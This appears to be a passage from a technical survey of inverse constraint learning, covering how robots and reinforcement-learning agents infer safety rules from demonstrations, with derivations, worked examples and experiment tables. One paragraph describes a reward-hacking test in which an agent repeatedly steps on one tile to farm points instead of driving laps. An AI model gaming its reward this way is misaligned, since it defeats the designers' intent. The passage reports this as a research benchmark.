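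Another test comes closer to the case where the learner can't see a rule's purpose. A simulated robot had to cross hilly terrain, where it would slip on steep ground. The learner modeled the robot as a simple car that never slipped, but it had a map of the terrain's slope. From a single demonstration, it recovered the exact rule, which was to stay on slopes below 0.05. It could do this because Chou and colleagues had given it slope, the feature the rule depended on.

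A later paper, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), lets the learner assume a shape for the unsafe region, such as a box. The learner can then prove whether some places that no demonstration visited are safe. For example, if two points on a line are known to be safe, something between them is known to be unsafe, and the unsafe region is a single interval, then everything beyond the two points must also be safe. A learner that treats each cell separately can't draw this conclusion. But if there are really two unsafe regions, a learner that assumes there is only one may certify the second as safe.

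All these proofs require an optimal expert, or at least a known limit on how far the expert falls short. If a demonstration's cost may be up to 10% higher than necessary, we can't conclude that a trajectory with 5% lower cost is unsafe. Chou and colleagues tested demonstrations from people steering a car in a driving simulator. They treated trajectories with less than 90% of the human's cost as certainly unsafe, and between 90% and 100% they let the probability of being unsafe fall steadily from one to zero. The errors were larger than in their other experiments, as they had expected. They also chose this scale by hand, whereas Scobee and Sastry derive their probabilities from a model of how people choose.

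### The most surprising absence

Scobee and Sastry start from the maximum-entropy model, with the rationality parameter $\beta$ absorbed into the scale of the reward. If $C$ is a constraint set, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ that $C$ permits is

$$P_C(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad\text{where}\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\text{ permitted by }C} e^{R(\xi')} .$$

Trajectories that $C$ forbids have probability zero. The *partition function* $Z(C)$ is the sum of the weights $e^{R}$ of all trajectories still allowed. Forbidding more trajectories makes $Z(C)$ smaller, which raises the probability of those that remain.

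For $N$ independent demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$, the probabilities multiply:

$$P_C(\mathcal{D})=P_C(\xi_1)\times\cdots\times P_C(\xi_N)=\frac{e^{R(\xi_1)+\cdots+R(\xi_N)}}{Z(C)^{N}} .$$

This holds if $C$ permits every demonstration; otherwise the probability is zero. If all candidate constraint sets are equally probable beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the most probable set after seeing the demonstrations is the one that makes them most likely. The rewards in the numerator don't depend on $C$, so the learner only has to minimize $Z(C)$ without forbidding any demonstration.

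Now let $m(C)$ be the probability, under the nominal model, that a trajectory breaks $C$. Since each trajectory's probability is proportional to its weight, removing a fraction $m(C)$ of the probability removes the same fraction of the total weight:

$$Z(C)=Z(\varnothing)\,\big(1-m(C)\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P_C(\mathcal{D})}{P_\varnothing(\mathcal{D})}=\frac{1}{(1-m(C))^{N}} .$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no added constraints. The best constraint set is therefore the one that no demonstrator violated but that an expert without those constraints would have been most likely to violate. An avoided shortcut is strong evidence of a prohibition because the nominal model gives it a high probability, while an avoided roundabout route is weak evidence because its probability was low even without a constraint.

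Suppose there are three routes to a goal, with rewards of −2 for a shortcut, −4 for a detour and −7 for a long way round. Ten demonstrators all take the detour. The probabilities are:

| Route | Reward | No constraint | Shortcut forbidden | Shortcut and long way forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −2 | 0.876 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | −4 | 0.118 | 0.953 | 1 |
| Long way | −7 | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0 |

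With no constraint, the chance that all ten people take the detour is about one in two billion. Forbidding the shortcut raises it to 61%. This is a gain of 2.08 *nats* per demonstration, measured as the increase in the natural logarithm of the detour's probability. Forbidding the long way as well raises the chance to 100% but adds only 0.05 nats per demonstration.

The last column shows a problem with maximising the likelihood alone. The demonstrations are most likely when everything else is forbidden, so a learner that can choose any constraint set will ban whatever nobody did. Scobee and Sastry deal with this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping when new ones no longer improve the fit to the demonstrations much.

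### Adding one constraint at a time

The candidates are *minimal constraints*, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature. To rank them, the learner computes how much probability each would remove, meaning the share of trajectories under the nominal model that would violate it. Ziebart and colleagues had an algorithm for the average number of times a trajectory visits a state, but it counts a trajectory that passes through a state three times as three visits, even though forbidding the state removes that trajectory only once. Scobee and Sastry changed the calculation to count only a trajectory's first visit to each state.

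The learner discards any candidate that would forbid a demonstration and, from the rest, adds the one that removes the most probability. It then recalculates the probabilities under the new constraint and repeats. If a new constraint leaves some state with no permitted action, the learner also forbids the actions that lead there, and continues backwards until no dead ends remain.

Choosing the best combination of constraints is a version of the *maximum coverage problem*. In its general form, one has a collection of overlapping sets and must pick a fixed number of them to cover as much as possible. Here the things to cover are the trajectories that nobody demonstrated, weighted by their probability, and each constraint covers the trajectories it forbids. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. But picking the set that adds the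 most each time is fast and never does too badly. Scobee and Sastry's Theorem 1 carries over the known guarantee. After $i$ picks, the learner has removed at least a fraction

$$1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}$$

of the probability that the best combination of $i$ constraints would remove. This is 100% for one pick, 75% for two and 70% for three, and it approaches 63% as the number grows.

The guarantee is weaker for likelihood than for probability removed. If the best pair of constraints removes 99% of the probability, it makes each demonstration 100 times more likely. A greedy pair that just meets the guarantee removes 74%, which makes each demonstration about four times more likely.

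The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the true rules. For example, suppose there are six equally tempting routes, with cell A on routes 1 to 3, cell B on routes 4 to 6, and cell C on routes 2 to 5. The real rules forbid only A and B. The greedy learner picks C first because that removes four routes at once, then needs both A and B to remove the other two, so it ends up forbidding all three cells. If every route through C also passes through A or B, no demonstration can contradict the ban on C. But if someone later opened a safe route through C, the learner would wrongly avoid it.

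### When to stop

To decide when to stop, Scobee and Sastry use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the model's predictions are from what the demonstrators did:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathcal{D}}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_{\xi}P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)} .$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{D}}(\xi)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory $\xi$. The divergence is zero if the model predicts exactly these shares. The learner keeps a new constraint only if it lowers the divergence by more than a threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set at 0.1 in their main experiments.

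In the example with three routes, the divergence starts at 2.13. Forbidding the shortcut lowers it by 2.08, so the learner keeps that constraint. Also forbidding the long way would lower it by only 0.05, so the learner stops without adding that constraint.

The reduction in divergence equals the gain in nats per demonstration, which is $-\ln(1-m)$ if the new constraint removes a fraction $m$ of the remaining probability. This gain exceeds the 0.1 threshold only if $m$ is more than about 9.5%. The learner therefore adds a rule only if its model predicts that people without the rule would break it at least that often.

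Scobee and Sastry chose this measure because, unlike the total likelihood, it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. But this means the learner can fail to add a rule despite strong evidence. If the long way is allowed, there is a 61% chance that none of ten demonstrators takes it, so its absence is weak evidence of a prohibition. Among 1,000 demonstrators, the model predicts that about 47 would take it. If none do, chance is not a believable explanation, but the gain is still 0.05 nats per demonstration, so the learner doesn't add the rule.

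The result also depends on how careful the learner thinks the demonstrators are. If we halve all the rewards in the example, which is the same as halving $\beta$, forbidding the long way now gains 0.20 nats, and the learner adds it to the list. The ten walks are the same, but a less careful walker would take the long way more often, so its absence is more surprising. A learner that underestimates how careful its demonstrators are can therefore infer prohibitions on routes they avoided only because the routes were bad.

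### A grid and a room

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid, where an agent had to take as short a route as possible from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The agent could move in eight directions, and some cells had a "green" or "blue" feature. The true rules included a forbidden feature, forbidden actions and forbidden states. From 100 demonstrations generated by the maximum-entropy model, the learner identified constraints of all three kinds, all of which matched the true rules. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that agents would rarely make on this task even if it were allowed.

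They then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, and measured the false-positive rate, the share of selected constraints that weren't real. They averaged each result over ten sets of demonstrations. Lower thresholds gave more false positives, because the learner also accepted constraints that explained little. More demonstrations gave fewer false positives, because a single visit to a cell rules it out as a constraint.

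With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learner matched the observed behaviour closely but had a high false-positive rate. A good fit to the demonstrations therefore does not show that the learned rules are right. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1 because it gave few false positives on this grid, where they knew the true constraints. Someone learning unknown rules could not choose a threshold this way.

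The second experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and used the nominal reward they had learned from walks without the obstacle. The learner could forbid only cells, and its map didn't show the obstacle. The learner correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle of the room.

The learner left out some cells that the obstacle covered and forbade three that were clear. The missing cells did little harm in this task, because the forbidden cells already made people unlikely to reach them. This resembles the limit that Chou and colleagues proved, because once the learner has closed off the way into a region, it has little evidence about what lies behind. A lower threshold might have added the missing cells, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added more false ones.

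Both experiments relied on demonstrations that never broke the rules. If even one volunteer had stepped on a corner of the obstacle, the learner would not have forbidden that cell.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The derivation assumes that the demonstrator knows where each action leads. Suppose instead that a walker can cross a frozen pond or go around it. Going around has a reward of −4. Crossing has a reward of 0 if the ice holds, which happens 10% of the time, and −10 if it breaks. The average reward for crossing is −9, so a sensible walker goes around.

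If we weight each outcome by $e^{R}$ times its probability, the lucky crossing gets a weight of 0.1, while going around gets only 0.018. The model then predicts that 85% of walkers will cross, because it treats luck as something they can choose. When everyone goes around, the learner infers that something forbids crossing, although the walkers were only avoiding a risk that wasn't worth taking.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, avoid this mistake by using *causal entropy*. In their model, each choice depends only on what the demonstrator knows at the time. The learner works backwards from the last step and calculates

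$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\ln\!\!\sum_{a\text{ permitted}}\!\! e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad P(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)} .$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, averaged over the possible next states $s'$, and $V_t(s)$ combines the values of all the permitted actions. On the frozen pond, the model now gives crossing a probability of 0.7%. It already predicts that people will go around, so the learner doesn't need to add a prohibition to explain why they do.

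Random outcomes also make it less clear what a prohibition means. On slippery ground, even a careful person may slide into a forbidden cell. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggests assuming that whoever collected the demonstrations discarded these runs. If an action leads to a forbidden state one time in ten, a tenth of its uses are missing from the data, so the learner rescales the probabilities of the other outcomes. Scobee notes that the rescaled probabilities describe the selected data rather than the environment itself.

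McPherson and colleagues instead limit risk. Their *chance constraints* give each restricted state $x$ a tolerance $\psi(x)$ and permit an action only if its chance of leading directly to $x$ is at most $\psi(x)$. A tolerance of 0 forbids any action that could lead directly to $x$, and a tolerance of 1 has no effect.

The learner estimates the tolerance from the riskiest step in the demonstrations. Suppose the riskiest step that hikers take near a crater has a 3% chance of making them fall in. The learner sets the tolerance at 3%, because a lower value would rule out that step and a higher one would explain the hikers' caution less well. It sets a higher tolerance only if 3% would leave some state without any permitted action. Because the estimate depends on a single step, one reckless hiker can raise it for the whole group.

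The tolerance also applies to each step separately. A hiker who takes ten steps, each with a 10% risk of falling in, has a 65% chance of falling in at some point, even though no step exceeds a 10% tolerance. Unlike a soft constraint on total cost, a chance constraint therefore doesn't limit the danger of a whole trip.

To compare candidates, McPherson and colleagues calculate the ratio

$$F=e^{\,V^{\text{new}}_0(s_0)-V^{\text{old}}_0(s_0)},$$

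where $s_0$ is the starting state and the two values are with and without the new constraint. Adding the constraint makes each demonstration $1/F$ times more likely, so the learner picks the candidate with the smallest $F$. When outcomes are certain, $F$ equals $1-m$, and the method agrees with Scobee and Sastry's. In the example with three routes, forbidding the shortcut gives $F=0.124$, so the detour becomes about eight times more likely. The learner can work out $F$ during the same backward calculation that gives the values, which keeps the computing time at the same order as for the earlier method.

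McPherson and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the other seven directions. The first few constraints the learner picked greatly increased the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gains fell off after the fourth. The fifth was also correct, but the sixth was a harmless cell on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The researchers write that the learner had recovered the true constraints by the fifth pick, but they also describe others outside that area that it missed.

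McPherson and colleagues fixed the risk tolerance at 25% for every cell, so the experiment did not test whether the method can learn how much risk people accept. A deliberate step into a neighbouring cell succeeds 90% of the time, while an accidental slip into a particular cell happens about 1.4% of the time. Any tolerance between those two numbers would forbid the same moves. The results therefore support the method's handling of random slips but don't show that it can tell a cautious demonstrator from a bold one.

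These methods also need a list of states, which grows quickly with the number of variables. If each variable is split into 50 divisions, two variables give 2,500 cells and four give more than six million. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) built tables that approximate continuous motion and used them to recover constraints on simulated pendulums with two and four state variables. They could identify the most likely constraints even when the demonstrations covered only a small part of the state space. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* avoids the table by training a reinforcement-learning agent on the nominal task and sampling its trajectories to estimate how often the agent would break each candidate constraint. Both methods choose constraints from a list of candidates, whereas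 later methods train a neural network to represent the constraint.

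## How are constraints learned in continuous worlds with unknown dynamics?

A walking robot's position, joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no list of candidate constraints can be complete, and often nobody can write down exactly how the robot will move. In 2021, Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that can evaluate any step, and had their learner practise in a simulator instead of calculating with known dynamics.

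### A classifier in place of a list

The network is a *classifier* $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. It takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the step is allowed. Multiplying these numbers along a trajectory $\xi$ gives $\zeta_\theta(\xi)$, which replaces the all-or-nothing indicator in the maximum-entropy model. The average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations is then

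$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta R(\xi_i)+\ln\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\big]-\ln\int e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\zeta_\theta(\xi)\,d\xi .$$

The integral is the continuous version of Scobee and Sastry's partition function, and there is usually no way to calculate it. But to train the network, the learner only needs the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

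Here $\pi_\theta$ is the maximum-entropy policy under the current classifier. The learner can estimate the first term from recordings of the expert and the second from recordings of its own practice runs. The first term raises the rating of steps the expert took, and the second lowers the rating of steps the learner took. If the expert and the learner take a step equally often, the two effects cancel.

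Training therefore alternates between two jobs. The learner trains a policy that earns as much reward as it can under the current classifier, then updates the classifier by comparing that policy's trajectories with the expert's. (Kim and colleagues later described this alternation as a game.)

The two bridges show how the process settles down. Using the earlier made-up numbers with $\beta=1$, suppose the classifier fully allows everything except the lower bridge:

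| Classifier's rating of the lower bridge | Learner's chance of crossing it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 35% |
| 0.001 | 5% |

No expert crosses the lower bridge, so only the second term of the gradient applies there, and its size is proportional to the learner's chance of crossing. The rating falls quickly at first, then slows as the learner stops using the bridge.

With few demonstrations, the network could simply learn to allow the recorded steps and nothing else. Anwar and colleagues discourage this with a *sparsity regulariser*, an extra term in the objective:

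$$-\,\delta\sum_{\xi}\big|1-\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big| ,$$

summed over the demonstrations and the practice runs. It subtracts up to $\delta$ for each trajectory that the classifier rules out, so a prohibition has to improve the likelihood enough to be worth the charge. This does the same work as Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold, and someone has to choose $\delta$ by hand too.

The method approximates hard constraints with a soft one. The classifier's output never reaches exactly 1, so every trajectory registers a small constraint violation, and no policy could meet a budget of zero. Anwar and colleagues therefore set a very small budget and use a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the penalty for violations during training.

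### Getting more out of each practice run

Training a policy is slow, and the gradient calls for a new one after every change to the classifier. To save time, the learner makes several updates with the same practice runs. These runs then come from a policy that matched an older classifier with weights $\bar\theta$, so they contain too many of the steps the classifier has since marked down. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each step the weight

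$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{\zeta_\theta(s,a)}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}(s,a)} .$$

If the rating of the lower bridge has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, each old crossing counts as a fifth of one.

The correction works only while the old and new policies are similar. If the new policy would often visit states that the old one rarely visited, a few recorded steps get very large weights, and the estimate depends on which steps happened to be sampled. The formula for the weights also assumes that the partition function has hardly changed. The learner therefore estimates the KL divergence between the two policies and stops updating once the divergence passes a threshold. It then trains a new policy and collects new runs. In tests on a simulated robot, both importance sampling and early stopping were important to the method's success.

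### Robots that may not run backwards

The first test was about reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The agent was supposed to go clockwise around a track, earning 3 points whenever it moved onto a golden tile. An agent trained on the points alone stepped back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert who drove laps. The learner has to forbid a way of moving rather than the tile itself, because the tile is on the proper route.

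The other two tests used simulated robots. HalfCheetah has 18 state variables and earns reward for the distance it covers at each step. Ant has 113 and earns reward for moving away from its starting point. Running backwards is easier for both, so the hidden rule barred them from going backwards past $x=-3$. Breaking the rule ended the episode in the environment used for scoring, but the learner trained in an environment without the rule.

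Anwar and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. The first was an ordinary classifier trained to distinguish the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent. The second was a version of *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) that also used the known task reward. In GAIL, a network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded when the network can't. Both the constraint learner and the GAIL baseline reached the expert's level in all three tests. The ordinary classifier did much worse.

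The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers transferred the constraints learned from Ant to other robots. One was an Ant with two legs disabled, and the other was a Point robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10, a path that runs well into the forbidden region. With the constraint learner's classifier, both robots reached expert level. With either baseline's classifier, they broke no constraints but received less reward than an agent that ignored the constraints, because the baselines' constraints were too broad for the robots to do their tasks.

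The GAIL baseline had looked just as good as the constraint learner on the original task, so matching the expert on that task did not show that it had found the rule. The new robots treated all three classifiers as constraints, and two were too broad, probably because a network trained to tell two walkers apart can use any difference between them, including harmless differences in gait. This failure differs from the one that Yue and colleagues studied, where a learned penalty is too small for a new task.

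The result for the disabled Ant is more impressive than the one for Point. Point has no legs, so for that test the researchers had to retrain the classifier on Ant's position alone, which also prevented it from learning a constraint on joints by mistake.

Besides the restriction to deterministic outcomes, Anwar and colleagues acknowledged that their early method needs a simulator, which can be hard to build for something like an industrial plant. Liu and colleagues point out that the expert and learner visit many of the same safe states, where conflicting updates can slow training and lead the classifier to forbid some of those states.

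### What pressing against a limit reveals

Research in optimal control offers a way to locate a limit without training a policy. Suppose a driver's reward for driving at speed $v$ is $-(v-120)^2$, so 120 km/h is ideal, but the driver keeps to exactly 100. At that speed, the reward is still rising at a rate of 40 per km/h. A driver who was free to speed up would do so, so there must be a limit at 100. If the driver keeps to 120 instead, where the reward is flat, we learn only that the limit is no lower than 120.

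The *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions* state this in general. Write a constraint as $c\le 0$, so that $c$ is zero exactly at the limit. With suitable regularity conditions, the best permitted choice satisfies

$$\nabla r=\lambda\,\nabla c,\qquad c\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda c=0 .$$

The first condition, *stationarity*, requires the gradient of the reward to equal the gradient of the constraint scaled by the multiplier $\lambda$. This multiplier measures how fast the achievable reward would rise if the limit were loosened. The last condition, *complementary slackness*, allows $\lambda$ to be positive only where $c=0$. For the driver at 100 km/h, $c=v-100$ and $\lambda=40$. A whole trajectory has one $\lambda$ per time step, plus multipliers for the dynamics that link each state to the next.

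These conditions hold even if the demonstrator has found only a *local* optimum, meaning that no small permitted change would improve the result. A hiker who takes the quickest path along one side of a valley qualifies, even if the other side would have been quicker. But the learner needs to know the gradients of the reward and the dynamics, which a simulator alone may not provide.

Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, study problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and flat boundaries. A learner that knows the number of boundaries and when the demonstrator was touching each one can recover them exactly from enough independent points of contact. For example, two points determine a straight wall on a floor plan.

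Demonstrations usually don't show when the demonstrator was touching a constraint boundary. In that case, Papadimitriou and Li look for boundaries and multipliers that come as close as possible to satisfying the KKT conditions, while permitting every demonstrated state. The remaining mismatch is the *KKT residual*. Finding the multipliers is a least-squares problem when the boundary is held fixed, and finding the boundary is one when the multipliers are held fixed. The learner alternates between the two. This always converges, though not necessarily to the true boundary. If the number of boundaries is also unknown, the learner adds them one at a time until another barely reduces the residual.

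### Learning the dynamics from the demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to systems with unknown dynamics in October 2026. They fit a neural network $\hat f$ to the demonstrations, so that $\hat f(s_t,a_t)$ predicts the next state, and then use the derivatives of $\hat f$ in the KKT conditions.

They first tested it on constraints whose form the learner knew except for one number, using a single expert trajectory for each system:

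| System | Unknown number | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Squared radius of an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 |
| Quadcopter | Squared radius of an obstacle | 64 | 64 |
| HalfCheetah | Lowest permitted position | −3 | −2.98 |
| Ant | Lowest permitted position | −3 | −2.05 |

The learned limit for Ant excludes almost one unit of track that is actually permitted. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that fit the KKT conditions less well. The method also has to permit every recorded position, so the ant in the recording apparently stopped well short of the real limit, and the recording therefore gave little information about where that limit was.

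An earlier offline method called ICSDICE, tested on the same one-number constraints, learned a limit of −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for Ant. The HalfCheetah limit forbids more than half of the permitted backward track, and the Ant limit would let the robot go almost one unit too far.

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces ICSDICE, a method for situations where practising in the environment is dangerous or expensive. ICSDICE searches fixed recordings for patterns of behaviour that would yield more reward than the expert's, and infers constraints from what those patterns contain. Chou and colleagues' search for lower-cost trajectories follows the same logic. But ICSDICE can find higher-reward behaviour only if someone has recorded it, so it needs a second dataset from policies that may have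 broken the rules.

### Imagined shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues' main method, *Counterfactual KKT* (CF-KKT), represents the constraint as a neural network $\hat c$ that is positive for forbidden steps. It learns from the expert's demonstrations alone, using the learned dynamics to simulate unsafe behaviour, so it needs no recordings of such behaviour.

The learner takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 altered versions by adding random noise to the actions. It runs the original actions and each altered version through $\hat f$ from the same starting state. An altered version counts as a counterfactual if it scores higher than the original. The score includes an estimate of the reward after the last step, because a robot that lunges forward may do well for 24 steps and then fall over.

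As with Chou and colleagues' cheaper trajectories, every such counterfactual must break the rule somewhere if the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one. Here the learned dynamics and the estimate of later reward must also be exact. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, so the test is only a guide. The loss trains $\hat c$ to be high on the counterfactuals that pass:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\max\!\big(m-\bar c_k,\,0\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k},$$

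where $\bar c_k$ is the average of $\hat c$ over the steps of counterfactual $k$, $w_k$ is 1 if it passed and 0 if not, and $m$ is a margin. The reasoning implies only that at least one step is forbidden, but this loss puts the blame on all 24.

A second loss applies the KKT conditions to the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KKT}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla \hat L_t\big\|^2+w_p\max(\hat c,0)^2+w_c(\tilde\lambda_t\hat c)^2+w_a|\hat c|\Big],$$

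$$\text{with}\qquad \hat L_t=-r+\tilde\lambda_t\,\hat c+\tilde\nu_t^{\top}\big(\hat f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big).$$

The gradient is with respect to the state and action, $\tilde\lambda_t$ and $\tilde\nu_t$ are multipliers for the constraint and the dynamics, and the $w$'s are weights chosen by hand. The first term is the stationarity residual. The second penalizes forbidding anything the expert did, and the third penalizes a large multiplier away from the limit. The last term keeps $\hat c$ close to zero on the demonstrations, which amounts to assuming that the expert was working near the edge of what was allowed.

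This is a loose version of the KKT conditions. The learner calculates $\tilde\lambda_t$ from $\hat c$ instead of solving for it, so that $\tilde\lambda_t$ is small well inside the permitted region and grows towards the limit. The loss also treats each step separately, although the true conditions link each step to the next. Zhang and colleagues tried linking the steps, but training broke down numerically on two robots and the reward collapsed in the other environments.

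The complete method minimises the sum of the two losses, and neither is enough alone. With only the counterfactual loss, the learner rejected every transition in a set of test recordings from suboptimal policies. With only the KKT loss, it allowed too many transitions in four of five environments. With both losses, the share of transitions it allowed was closest to the share the true constraint would allow, but the learner was still too strict in all five.

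### How well do the imagined shortcuts work?

Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions in four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, dividing the area shared by both regions by the total area covered by either. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. For every method, they counted the 15% of positions with the highest learned cost as forbidden, so the comparison tests whether each method located the obstacles correctly, not whether it could determine their size.

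The next experiments used robots with unknown dynamics and no given form for the constraint. CF-KKT learned its constraint from about 50,000 expert transitions, and ICSDICE used those plus 200,000 transitions from suboptimal policies. The next table shows how many steps in each 1,000-step episode violated the constraint, averaged over ten seeds. The last column gives the probability that CF-KKT's network assigns a higher cost to a forbidden state than to a permitted one. Guessing would score 0.5.

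| Robot and hidden rule | ICSDICE violations | CF-KKT violations | CF-KKT ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 0.62 |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 0.60 |
| HalfCheetah, position at least −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 0.99 |
| Walker, forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 0.71 |

CF-KKT reduced violations in every case, by 35% to 97%, though for HalfCheetah the reduction was smaller than the spread between seeds. Rewards rose on two tasks, while on the other three the extra safety came with some loss of reward.

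In the last two columns, more accurate ranking does not always go with a larger drop in violations. The learner ranked states almost perfectly for HalfCheetah, where violations fell least. For Hopper it ranked them only a little better than guessing, yet violations fell by 84%. One reason may be that its constraint for Hopper was very strict. It admitted 24% of the suboptimal transitions, while the true rule would have admitted 45%. A learner can therefore keep violations low with a broad prohibition that covers much of what is really forbidden, without having found the true rule.

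These results also depend partly on unsafe data. CF-KKT learned its constraints without the suboptimal recordings, but the researchers then filtered out the steps the constraint rejected and used the rest to train the policies they were testing, to keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair. A system that uses no unsafe data at any stage would need another way to train its policy.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the counterfactuals against the true rules. At least 92% of those that passed the score test contained a violation. For HalfCheetah, none broke the rule at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last, because changed actions take time to move the robot. However, these violations are in states predicted by $\hat f$, which was trained only on expert transitions. Its predictions may be poor when the noise pushes the robot into movements no expert made.

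The method also assumes that the reward and its gradients are known. When a neural network trained only to predict reward values replaced the true reward, violations for HalfCheetah rose to 133.5. Training the network to match the true reward's gradients as well reduced violations to 51.1, but a learner that didn't know the reward wouldn't have those gradients.

### Caution without an explicit constraint

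In February 2026 Papadopoulos and Vouros introduced SafeQIL, which doesn't produce an explicit constraint. They argue that judging whole trajectories, as Anwar and colleagues do, can be far too strict. If a classifier rates each of 500 steps as 99% likely to be safe, the product of those probabilities is below 1%. They say this approach can also be too lax, because a large reward can outweigh real doubt about some steps.

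SafeQIL judges each state by how much it resembles the demonstrated ones. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs with the demonstrations, and the learner mixes the task reward $r$ with a penalty for unfamiliarity:

$$R=\phi(s)\,r+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\ln\phi(s).$$

For a step with a task reward of 1, this comes to 0.89 if $\phi$ is 0.9, 0.15 if $\phi$ is 0.5 and −1.97 if $\phi$ is 0.1. The learner adds up these values over future steps, so an action in an unfamiliar state can still have a high value if it leads back to familiar states. A further term in the loss prevents overestimation by discouraging values in unfamiliar states that are higher than the value at the closest demonstrated state.

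Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, none of which broke a safety rule. They compared SafeQIL with several methods, including an unconstrained agent and VICRL, a descendant of Anwar and colleagues' method that learns a probability distribution over how permissible each step is. The table shows the average reward, then the average safety cost:

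| Task | Human | Unconstrained | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4, 0 | 27.5, 49.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 5.3, 34.2 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392.2 | 26.3, 5.5 | 27.1, 29.3 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299.3 | −14.1, 34.7 | −3.8, 70.1 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245.4 | −9.1, 55.8 | −0.6, 57.2 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 92% lower than the unconstrained agent's on every task. But it lost most of the reward on the first task, and its reward was negative on both car tasks. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but it earned even less reward on the car tasks. On the first task, VICRL earned more reward than the human, but its cost was higher than the unconstrained agent's. The boundary task, which had the simplest rule, was the only one where either method matched the human's reward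 while also reducing the cost. No method matched the human's zero cost on any task.

The evidence for SafeQIL's design is thin. Each result comes from three seeds, and on the button task the safety cost varied between seeds by about as much as its average. When the researchers removed the limit on values in unfamiliar states, the average cost on the first task fell from 34.2 to 29.0, though it varied more and the reward was slightly lower. They also tuned every method to balance reward against the true safety cost, which someone who didn't know the rules couldn't measure.

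### What each method has to start with

| Method | Reward | Dynamics | Rule-breaking behaviour | Form of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Known | Simulator | The learner's own, during practice | Any rule about single steps |
| Papadimitriou and Li | Known quadratic cost | Known linear equations | None | Flat boundaries |
| Quan and colleagues (ICSDICE) | Recorded | Recorded transitions | Recordings that may include it | Not fixed in advance |
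| Zhang and colleagues, known form | Known, with slopes | Learned from demonstrations | None | Known except for a number |
| Zhang and colleagues (CF-KKT) | Known, with slopes | Learned from demonstrations | Imagined only | Not fixed in advance |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros (SafeQIL) | Observed at each step | Live practice | The learner's own, during practice | No explicit constraint |

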